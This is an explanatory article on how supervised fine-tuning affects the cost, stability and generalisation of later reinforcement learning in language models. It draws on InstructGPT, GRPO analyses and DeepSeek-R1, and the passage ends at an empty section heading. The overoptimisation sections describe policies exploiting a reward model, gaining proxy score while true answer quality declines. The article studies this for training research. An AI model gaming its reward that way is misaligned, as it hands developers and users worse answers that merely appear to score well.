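# How supervised fine-tuning affects the cost, stability and generalisation of later reinforcement learning

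## What supervised fine-tuning hands to reinforcement learning

A large language model first goes through a long stage of training in which it learns to predict text. The result is called the base model, and it usually goes through two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model example answers and train it to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

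The order matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already produces at least sometimes. The supervised stage largely determines which answers those are. It therefore affects how much computing the second stage needs, whether that stage runs without breaking down, and how far its gains carry over to tasks outside the training set. In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude that a better score after supervised fine-tuning does not necessarily make a model a better starting point for reinforcement learning, so the model with the best test score may not be the best one to train further.

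### Imitating examples

An example answer is a demonstration, or a reasoning trace if it includes the working. People write some demonstrations, and stronger models generate many others. A language model produces an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. SFT minimises the loss

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

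averaged over all demonstrations. Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the demonstration, and π is the probability the model gives it. A token to which the model already gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. The size of the correction differs in the same direction. On the raw score that the model converts into a probability, the gradient for the demonstrated token is one minus its current probability, so 0.1 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. Demonstrations that the model finds improbable move it the most.

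The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss does not depend on whether an answer is correct. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* by rewriting SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning. The implied reward is 1/π(y | x) for the exact demonstration and zero for every other answer. A different but equally valid solution therefore gets no reward, and the reward for a demonstration is larger when the model was less likely to produce it.

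### Rewarding the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed example with a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements of which answers are better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a final number with the correct one or running unit tests. A reward model covers tasks that no program can check, but the model being trained may find answers that score well without being good.

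Much of the recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model samples a group of g answers, or rollouts. The scoring procedure gives each a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm computes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, and the update raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares the reward with the prediction of a separately trained value network. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves the memory and computation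 that the value network needs.

Two further terms limit how far an update can go. For each token GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − β · KL,

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling, and β sets the strength of a penalty explained below. The clip removes the incentive to push ρ outside a narrow band. This has an awkward consequence for rare tokens, which *DAPO* (2025), a description of an open training system, works out. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token at probability 0.01 reaches the cap at 0.012, while for a token at 0.9 the cap lies above 1 and never binds. If the supervised stage has made a useful way of starting a solution very rare, reinforcement learning can bring it back only in small steps.

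The KL term is a penalty on drift. KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π / π₀).

The penalty is zero when the two models agree and grows as π favours answers that are unlikely under π₀. The reference π₀ is usually the SFT model, so SFT then supplies both the starting point for RL and the model that the penalty keeps π close to. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient β of 0.04. *DAPO* dropped the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, whereas RLHF aims to adjust behaviour while staying close to the initial model.

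### Measuring what a model can do

Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is right, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k is. Pass@k can be much higher than pass@1. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested a version of Codex, an early programming model, that solved 37.7% of their problems with one sample and 77.5% within a hundred. They also show three example problems that a Codex model solves in a single sample with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The third adds almost nothing to pass@1, but a hundred attempts would solve it about 39% of the time.

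Sampling exactly k answers and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw n answers, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-answer subsets that contain no correct answer. It is tempting to plug the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, but that estimate is biased. Take p = 0.5 and two samples. The observed rate is 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and the plug-in estimate of pass@2 averages 0.625, where the truth is 0.75. The subset formula averages exactly 0.75.

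Entropy describes how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token:

H = −Σᵥ π(v) log π(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and a 90–10 split has 0.33. *No Free Lunch* (2025) averages entropy over every position in the sampled answers, while Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, measure it only where the answer begins, so absolute values can't be compared across studies.

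Held-out SFT loss is the loss L from above, computed on demonstrations not used in training. When it rises while the training loss still falls, the model is overfitting, or memorising its examples. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure generalization loss. It can rank models trained on the same data for different lengths of time, but it cannot fairly rank models trained on different datasets, because the validation set may resemble one model's training data more closely than another's.

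### Why the starting success rate matters

If a model solves a given prompt with probability p on each independent rollout, it needs 1/p rollouts on average to get its first success. At p = 0.01, that is 100 rollouts to produce one success that RL can reinforce. If SFT raises p to 0.15, the average falls to about seven. This is the simplest argument for a supervised stage, and it applies to any algorithm that learns from sampled successes.

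GRPO adds a stricter requirement. When all g rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the rollouts contribute nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty. With right-or-wrong rewards this happens when all rollouts succeed, with probability pᵍ, or all fail, with probability (1 − p)ᵍ. The chance of a mixed group, one whose rewards differ, is therefore

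1 − pᵍ − (1 − p)ᵍ.

The spread of rewards inside a group follows from the same assumptions. If the group mean is r̄, the variance of the rewards is r̄(1 − r̄). The expected value of r̄ is p, and the expected value of r̄² is p² + p(1 − p)/g. Subtracting gives an expected variance of p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g, the expression that Aphale and Liu derive. For groups of eight:

| Success chance p | Average rollouts to first success | Mixed groups | Expected reward variance | Rollouts per mixed group |
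|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 8% | 0.009 | 104 |
| 0.083 | 12 | 50% | 0.067 | 16 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 73% | 0.112 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 99% | 0.219 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 34% | 0.042 | 24 |

When the success rate p is below 0.083, most groups of eight carry no signal. This threshold solves pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ = ½ for g = 8, and is very nearly 1 − 2^(−1/8) because p⁸ is negligible there. Aphale and Liu use it to explain why training stalled in one coding model and not in another. The threshold falls as group size increases, and they calculate 0.159 for groups of four, 0.042 for sixteen and 0.021 for thirty-two.

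Larger groups do little to reduce the number of rollouts a weak starting model needs. When the model's success rate p is small, the chance that a group of g rollouts is mixed, with both successes and failures, is roughly g times p. Each mixed group therefore takes roughly 1/p rollouts, whatever the group size. At p = 0.01, the average is 104 rollouts for groups of eight and 116 for groups of thirty-two. Raising p reduces this number, and SFT is one way to raise it.

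As the bottom row of the table shows, a model that already solves nearly everything in the training set also wastes most of its groups. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives, for a simplified form of the GRPO objective, that the gradient is largest at p = 0.5. *DRIFT* (2026) gives a working range of 0.2 to 0.8, within which at least 83.2% of groups are mixed. A supervised stage can therefore leave a model too weak or too strong for a set of prompts. If the model is too strong, switching to harder prompts may be enough.

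The variance formula applies only to advantages before they are divided by the standard deviation. Koyluoglu (2026) proves in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* that, after this division, the total size of the advantages in a mixed group is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. The total still peaks at an even split of right and wrong answers, but it falls more gradually on either side. The argument is weaker still for graded rewards, such as the share of unit tests passed, because eight failed programs can still receive eight different scores.

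### Why an average is not enough

The calculation so far applies to a single prompt. Developers usually see one average for a whole test set, which can be the same whether or not GRPO has any signal to learn from. For example, two models can both have a mean pass@1 of 0.15. If one has a 15% chance of solving each prompt, 73% of its groups of eight are mixed. If the other always solves 15% of the prompts and never solves the rest, none of its groups are mixed, so GRPO gets no signal.

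Real models fall between these extremes, and they can produce far fewer mixed groups than their average success rate suggests. Before any reinforcement learning, Koyluoglu had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, attempt each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times. It failed all eight attempts on 34.3% of the problems and solved all eight on 17.1%, leaving about 49% with mixed results. Its average success rate on the problems it was given in training was 39%. If it had had that chance of success on every problem, 98% of the groups of eight attempts would have been mixed.

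The share of mixed groups is a concave function of p, so for a given mean, differences in success chances between prompts can only lower it. Mean pass@1 therefore gives an upper bound on the signal. Measuring the signal itself requires sampling several answers per prompt and counting the prompts that produce both correct and incorrect answers. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines the fraction of such prompts as a separate measure.

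Pass@k helps calculate the share of groups with mixed results, which equals pass@g, where g is the group size, minus the share of groups in which every rollout is right. In Koyluoglu's problem set, the model solved 65.7% of the problems at least once in eight attempts and 17.1% every time, so 48.6% had mixed results. Bigger groups recover only part of the lost signal. With prompts drawn at random, 62% of groups of 4 gave no signal during training, compared with 48% for groups of 8, 37% for groups of 16 and 31% for groups of 32.

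A group with mixed rewards always produces a gradient, but not always a useful one. Koyluoglu tested a method that predicts which prompts will give mixed rewards. Across ten ways of dividing up the rollouts, the method removed between 55% and 96% of the groups without signal, but the share removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. Counting mixed groups is a good way to identify a starting model from which GRPO can barely learn, but a much weaker way to rank two starting models that both have plenty of signal.

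### Five meanings of a good supervised stage

Researchers may mean different things when they call one SFT model better than another. Most often they mean a higher score after SFT, normally pass@1 on a benchmark. This score is easy to measure and reflects what a user would notice, but it is an average with the limitation just described.

Coverage is the set of problems the model can solve at all, which researchers estimate with pass@k at a large k. Kang and colleagues use it, along with held-out SFT loss, to predict results after reinforcement learning. Coverage can include problems that rarely provide a group signal. For example, a problem with p = 0.01 has a pass@64 of 47%, but a group of eight has only an 8% chance of providing a signal each time the problem is visited.

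How much coverage matters depends on what reinforcement learning does, which is disputed. If it mostly turns occasional successes into reliable ones, the supervised stage limits what the final model can solve. Koyluoglu's results fit that view. With prompts drawn at random, training raised the average success rate from 37.5% to 40.9% and pass@16 only from 73.4% to 75.5%. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, however, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model directly from its base version, and pass@k rose by 13 to 30 percentage points for values of k up to 128. The two experiments differ in model, data and length of training, so neither refutes the other. It seems safest to treat coverage after SFT as a strong constraint on a short run and a looser one on a long run.

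Entropy is meant to measure variety among rollouts. Low entropy makes identical rollouts likely, and identical rollouts earn identical rewards. But entropy counts differences in wording, while GRPO learns from differences in outcome, so eight wrong answers worded differently still provide no signal. The evidence on entropy as a general measure is also mixed. *No Free Lunch* repeats an empirical formula from earlier work in which performance rises as entropy falls. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that the relation between the two varies so much by task that entropy is an unreliable guide on most benchmarks.

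Held-out SFT loss measures how well the model predicts demonstrations it was not trained on, which shows whether it has learned a pattern or memorised particular texts. This loss can rise while the benchmark score still improves, because it depends on how well the model predicts every token, while the benchmark checks only whether the final answer is right.

The remaining sense concerns the data more than the finished model. It is how close the demonstrations are to what the model would itself produce, which can be measured by the probability the model assigns to each demonstration before training on it. Yu and colleagues describe methods that choose, from several teachers' answers, the one the student model finds most probable, and others that have the model rewrite expert solutions in its own style. They also cite work in which models trained better on traces paraphrased by a language model,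 some of which contained errors, than on human-written ones, so a correct demonstration can still be a poor one for a particular model.

### Cost, stability and generalisation as outcomes

The simplest measure of cost is the number of rollouts, including any that the algorithm discards. The *DAPO* system discards groups of rollouts that all receive the same reward, then samples more until the batch is full. In Koyluoglu's comparison, it used 137 rollouts per step, while the other methods used 64. Processor time also matters, because long answers take longer to generate. In the study by Kang and colleagues, single runs lasted up to five days, and the experiments used more than a million GPU hours in total. A fair account also includes the cost of the supervised stage and its demonstrations.

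The compute that reinforcement learning needs can only be stated for a given target. In Koyluoglu's experiments, random selection of prompts reached 40% accuracy with half the rollouts that the predictive method needed, but it stopped improving at 41.6%, so it could not reach 42% with any budget in the study. Similarly, starting from a supervised fine-tuned model can let reinforcement learning reach a modest target with few rollouts but leave it unable to reach a higher one.

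Training is stable when reward and test scores keep rising or at least hold. One warning sign of instability is entropy collapse, in which entropy falls so far that the model stops trying different answers. *DAPO* reports it in a first run with plain GRPO, where some groups consisted of nearly identical responses. That run reached 30 points on a competition mathematics exam, and the same base model reached 50 after several changes to the algorithm. Another sign is a high share of outputs that hit the length limit. Zeng and colleagues found that this share stayed below 5% for most of their models, but it was high for one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, whose cut-off answers were full of mixed-language gibberish. Judged by average answer length alone, that model would have seemed to be improving. A third sign is large differences between runs that vary only in their random seed.

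Generalisation is the change in score on tasks that reinforcement learning did not train on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks, which differ in kind from the training tasks, are a harder test than new problems of the same kind, but papers differ on which tasks count as OOD. *DeepSeekMath* used reinforcement learning on questions from two English mathematics collections and counted every other benchmark as out of domain, including a Chinese mathematics test on which the score rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. That test differs from the training questions more in language and source than in task. The measured change also depends on the baseline. If SFT lowers an OOD score and reinforcement learning restores half the loss, the final model scores higher than the supervised model but still lower than the base model.

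## Human demonstrations before reinforcement learning in InstructGPT

InstructGPT is a family of models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3, its text-prediction model, to follow written instructions. It is the standard early example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on a broad range of requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a three-step procedure, which they applied to models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

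First, contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and SFT on these produced a supervised model. Second, contractors ranked four to nine model answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a 6-billion-parameter reward model learned to predict the rankings. Third, PPO trained the supervised model on 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring every answer.

For each pair of answers to a prompt x, the reward model r minimises

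−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Only the difference between two scores matters. A difference of 2 means an 88% chance that a contractor prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 0.2 means a 55% chance.

Supervised fine-tuning and PPO each improved contractors' ratings. Contractors rated plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, the supervised models, and the models trained with PPO. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time.

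### Three jobs for the supervised model

Reinforcement learning starts from the supervised model, which also generates most of the answers that contractors compare and serves as the reference for the KL penalty. A weak supervised model therefore harms the starting policy, the comparison data and the KL penalty.

The SFT model is PPO's starting point, so it limits which answers PPO can find and reinforce. In an example from outside RLHF, *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to produce formal models of business processes, using an algorithm that, like GRPO, ranks answers within a group. Without SFT on the task, the sampled answers were so uniformly poor that ranking them gave only noise, and the model settled into low-quality output. With SFT first, its syntactic quality score ended 0.262 higher. The model without task-specific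 SFT had already received general instruction training, so such training can still leave a model too weak to start RL on a specific format.

A poor supervised model harms the reward model through the comparisons used to train it. If the supervised model's answers are all about equally bad, contractors choose almost at random and their rankings carry little information. If none of the answers has some desirable quality, comparing them cannot train the reward model to score that quality highly. Ouyang and colleagues could partly correct for this because some of their comparisons used answers from models already trained with PPO.

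The reward model depended less on the supervised model's weights than on its answers. The main text of the InstructGPT paper says the reward model starts from the supervised model. According to the appendix, the final one started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets, and starting from plain GPT-3 or the supervised model gave similar results. However, all three starting models belong to the GPT-3 family. *RewardBench 2* (2025) ran PPO on one supervised model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models. Results dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different base than the policy (the model in training) or had learned from different prompts. Some of the reward models that scored best on the benchmark did not improve the policy.

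The third job is to anchor the KL penalty. InstructGPT's PPO maximises

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)), with β = 0.02.

If training reached the exact optimum, each answer's probability would be proportional to π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). With β = 0.02, an answer that is a thousand times less likely than another under the supervised model needs a reward only 0.14 higher to become equally likely. But small differences add up over a long answer. If each of 200 tokens is 0.25 nats less likely, the answer needs an extra point of reward. So if the supervised model gives a good style of answer low probability, the penalty discourages that style. Human ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2, so removing the penalty did not solve this.

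### Sixteen epochs and two epochs

Ouyang and colleagues found that SFT loss on held-out data rose after one epoch (one pass through the demonstrations). Human ratings and reward-model scores kept improving with more epochs, so they trained for 16. They chose the final supervised models by reward-model score, which predicted human preferences better than held-out loss did.

As with benchmark scores, the likely reason is that the loss counts every token, while a human judge accepts any good answer. A model that has become overconfident may give an acceptable word a probability of 0.001, which adds 6.9 to the loss at that position. A few such words can raise the average loss even while the model's own answers improve.

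It would be easy to conclude that 16 epochs of SFT made a good start for reinforcement learning. The appendices show that PPO started from different models:

| | Supervised models that people rated | Models that started PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs on demonstrations | 16 | 2 |
| Pretraining text mixed in | None reported | 10% |
| Basis for selection | Reward-model score | Low loss on held-out demonstrations and pretraining text |
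| Learning rate at 175 billion parameters | 5.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.45 × 10⁻⁶ |

OpenAI thus used one criterion to pick the best supervised model and another to pick the model to train further. Its researchers also compared several starting models for PPO, including models trained with one or two epochs of SFT and 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text. Only the 10% mix stood out, and the choice of starting model otherwise seemed to make little difference to PPO's results. The variants they list do not include a 16-epoch model.

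The InstructGPT results show that a supervised model's answers can improve while its held-out loss rises. They don't establish whether the same overfitting harms later reinforcement learning, which experiments on overtraining under verifiable rewards test directly. The PPO starting models were trained for two epochs, past the point where the supervised model's loss started rising, so slight overfitting may be harmless. However, they used a different data mix and learning rate, so their loss may have started rising at a different point.

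The pretraining text had to do with generalisation. PPO on customer prompts lowered scores on several public benchmarks, and OpenAI countered this by adding pretraining text during PPO as well. The scores of the 175-billion-parameter models on DROP, a test of reading comprehension, show where the losses arose:

| F1 score on DROP | No examples in the prompt | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
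| GPT-3 | 27.5 | 35.3 |
| Supervised, 16 epochs | 15.8 | 35.9 |
| PPO | 13.1 | 27.8 |
| PPO with pretraining text | 15.2 | 33.3 |

The supervised model's large deficit disappears when the prompt contains worked examples, so SFT seems to have changed how the model answers by default more than what it can do. Plain PPO scores below GPT-3 in both columns, which looks more like a real loss of ability. Because PPO did not start from the 16-epoch supervised model, the difference between the rows for these two models does not measure the effect of PPO alone.

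The added text also made PPO more stable and less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, all runs of the two smaller models with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

### Relevant demonstrations and large datasets

InstructGPT's 13,000 prompts were a small dataset even in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which turn standard language tasks into instructions. Both models did worse than the supervised model trained on contractors' demonstrations. The researchers point to the public collections' focus on classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

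Meta's developers reached a similar view a year later in *Llama 2* (2023), the report on the company's family of open models. It describes third-party SFT data as plentiful but often lacking in diversity and quality, especially for dialogue. The developers instead used demonstrations written to their own standards, and stopped at 27,540 because they found that tens of thousands were enough for a high-quality result. To check the data, they compared 180 human-written answers with the model's samples by hand. Once a model's samples match what annotators write, the model can learn little more by imitating them, and annotators' time is probably better spent on comparisons.

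Neither case isolates the effect of SFT data on later reinforcement learning. The FLAN and T0 comparison used ratings taken straight after SFT. Meta made its decision by judgement during development, without running RLHF in parallel on one model fine-tuned on a small, careful dataset and another fine-tuned on a large, careless one.

### When reward scores stop tracking human judgement

InstructGPT's reward models generalised well to new people, predicting the preferences of contractors from their training group 72.4% of the time and those of contractors outside it 69.6% of the time. Generalising to new kinds of answers is harder. As PPO changes the policy, it starts to produce answers unlike those in the comparisons used to train the reward model. The reward model's scores can then keep rising while the answers get worse, which is known as reward-model overoptimisation.

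Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied overoptimisation in the InstructGPT setting in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model in place of human judgement. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They fine-tuned every policy on the InstructGPT demonstrations for two epochs of supervised learning before optimising it against the proxies, and tracked the policies' scores under the gold model.

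The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the supervised model, the gain under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gain is back to zero at a d about 2.7 times as large, or a KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. Beyond that distance, the formula predicts a policy worse than the supervised model it came from.

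Random error in the reward model would not produce such a fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each point gained on the proxy then brings an expected gold gain of

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

That fraction is less than one but never negative, so more optimisation would bring disappointing gains but no losses. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

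Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. One such method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

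### Whether a better start reduces overoptimisation

The closest test in Gao and colleagues' study compares policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimised against the same reward model. The larger policy had a higher gold score after SFT and gained less from reinforcement learning. Gold scores for both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The larger policy therefore started with better answers, but the reward model was no harder to exploit. The comparison covers only two policies, which differ in size rather than in the quality of their demonstrations.

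Improving the reward model helped more. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

The KL penalty behaved like early stopping. It held the policy closer to the supervised model, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it. This result seems to conflict with InstructGPT's poor ratings at β = 0. Both results could hold if the InstructGPT run without a penalty continued past its peak. Gao and colleagues also warn that their finding may depend on training settings.

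Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the expected improvement over the starting policy is at most

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, and s is the standard deviation of true quality among answers. The proof combines two limits. First, a policy that moves K nats from its start can raise a normally distributed reward by at most s√(2K). Second, M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, and the best of n random answers is at most s√(2 log n) above the average. Once K exceeds log(2pM), the preference data cannot justify moving the policy further.

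Because of the logarithm, the data limit rises slowly as comparisons are added. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 10% if p = 1, and by about 25% if p = 0.001. To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(log M) plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. They selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy, so the result still needs checking under PPO.

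In this model, better SFT raises the average quality from which RL starts, but how far RL can usefully move from that starting point still depends on the preference data. SFT can also affect the gain through s. If it has made the language model's answers nearly equal in quality, choosing among them gains little, however accurate the reward model is.

When RLHF is repeated, the supervised checkpoint can also serve as the starting point for each new round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compared ways of starting each round after collecting fresh preferences. Returning to the supervised checkpoint every time, with the preference data from all rounds pooled, consistently led to less overoptimisation. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, overoptimisation carried over, entropy fell, and the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and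 fourth rounds. A better supervised model may not prevent overoptimisation, but developers can undo it by returning to the supervised checkpoint.

### Supervised starts in newer RLHF work

Recent experiments suggest that RLHF works only if the supervised model has reached a minimum standard. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) applied PPO to models of 70 to 500 million parameters and compared each model's gain in reward with its perplexity after SFT. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Models with a perplexity above about 20 (a loss of 3.0 nats per token) gained almost nothing or got worse, and every gain above 0.2 came from a model below that level. The proposed explanation is that a fluent model's answers stay within the reward model's training distribution.

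This is compatible with InstructGPT, where ratings improved as the loss worsened. The loss there varied between epochs of training for models that were already fluent, while here it separates models that can write passable text from those that cannot. The threshold is a correlation in a narrow range of model sizes, and the paper does not present it as universal.

The need for SFT also depends on the algorithm. In *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025), DPO performed poorly when started from a base model. A method that weights ordinary SFT updates by reward did about as well from the base model as from a supervised one, particularly with larger models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves, for a simplified policy, that the reward model that improves one starting model fastest can be slower than an alternative for another. A developer who replaces the supervised model may therefore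 need to choose the reward model again.

InstructGPT's contractors wrote their demonstrations by hand. In the work from 2023 to 2025 that Jiang and colleagues surveyed, researchers increasingly combined SFT with reinforcement learning, and moved from buying labels through commercial models' interfaces to generating data with open-weight models.

### Why a reward model can beat direct training

It is puzzling that InstructGPT's third step trains the policy against a reward model, because training directly on the human comparisons would seem simpler and lose nothing. The reward model contains no information beyond those comparisons, and sampling more answers from the policy adds no new human judgements.

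In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this intuition. A policy can act as a reward model if the log-probability it gives an answer is used as the score. If separate reward models can express exactly the same scoring functions as policies can, and training always finds the optimum, then fitting a reward model and optimising a policy against it gives the same result as fitting the policy directly.

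In practice the two differ. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with the same supervised checkpoint and human preferences for both routes. Offline DPO learned directly from the human comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the share of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones:

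| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| SFT, then online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| SFT, offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The runs in the second and third rows used the same number of updates, so extra training does not explain the advantage of online DPO. Swamy and colleagues also tested whether more sampled data would help by itself, but nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO hardly changed the result.

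Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so training a good reward model can take less preference data than training a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, a much smaller set than all possible policies. Consistent with this explanation, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones did.

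If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when writing a good answer is about as easy as judging one. In one test, the model wrote summaries of only two words, which makes writing almost as simple as judging. Online DPO then raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another, the score was the word overlap with a hidden reference summary, so a perfect judge would have to know the reference text, and anyone who knew it could write the perfect answer. Here online DPO lowered the score slightly, from 0.354 to 0.352. Both results matched the prediction, but the tests used a 1.4-billion-parameter model and an online form of DPO in place of PPO. In addition, the main comparison is with direct training on preferences, and for imitation of demonstrations Swamy and colleagues rely on a parallel argument and on other researchers' results.

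The win rates are also relevant to choosing which model to train further. Before online training, the larger DPO model's win rate was 24.4 points higher than the supervised model's, and afterwards it was 1.4 points lower. For the smaller model, the difference fell from 23.5 points to 3.2, even though the run that started from DPO had received an extra round of training. Most of the initial advantage disappeared during online training, but that advantage came from preference training, so the comparison does not directly test SFT.

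## DeepSeek-R1 trained with and without a supervised start

InstructGPT's developers always ran reinforcement learning from a supervised model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models that tested whether the supervised step is necessary. It trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning straight from the base model, but first trained R1 to imitate a few thousand long reasoning traces. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes both models. Some of its figures differ from those in the January preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

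### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

Both models start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek ran GRPO with groups of 16 rollouts and used fixed rules to assign two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between two tags. The prompt instructed the model to reason and then answer, but did not specify how to reason.

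The main test was AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with thirty numerical-answer problems. Pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. According to the Nature version, training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and performance jumped. The training after that change may explain why the preprint reported a lower pass@1 of 71.0%.

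R1-Zero could learn without a supervised start largely because its base model already solved enough problems. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME, nearly four times the 4.2% below which most groups of 16 answers provide no training signal. If it had had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, 93% of groups would have contained both correct and incorrect answers. The true share was lower because problems differ in difficulty, but many problems were also easier than AIME's. Accuracy was already about 55% early in training on the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems.

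Answers grew longer during training, and the model checked its work and tried other approaches more often. Words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent, according to the supplement to the Nature paper. The word "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and use of the two tags, so nothing in training favoured clear prose or a single language.

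### R1 stage by stage

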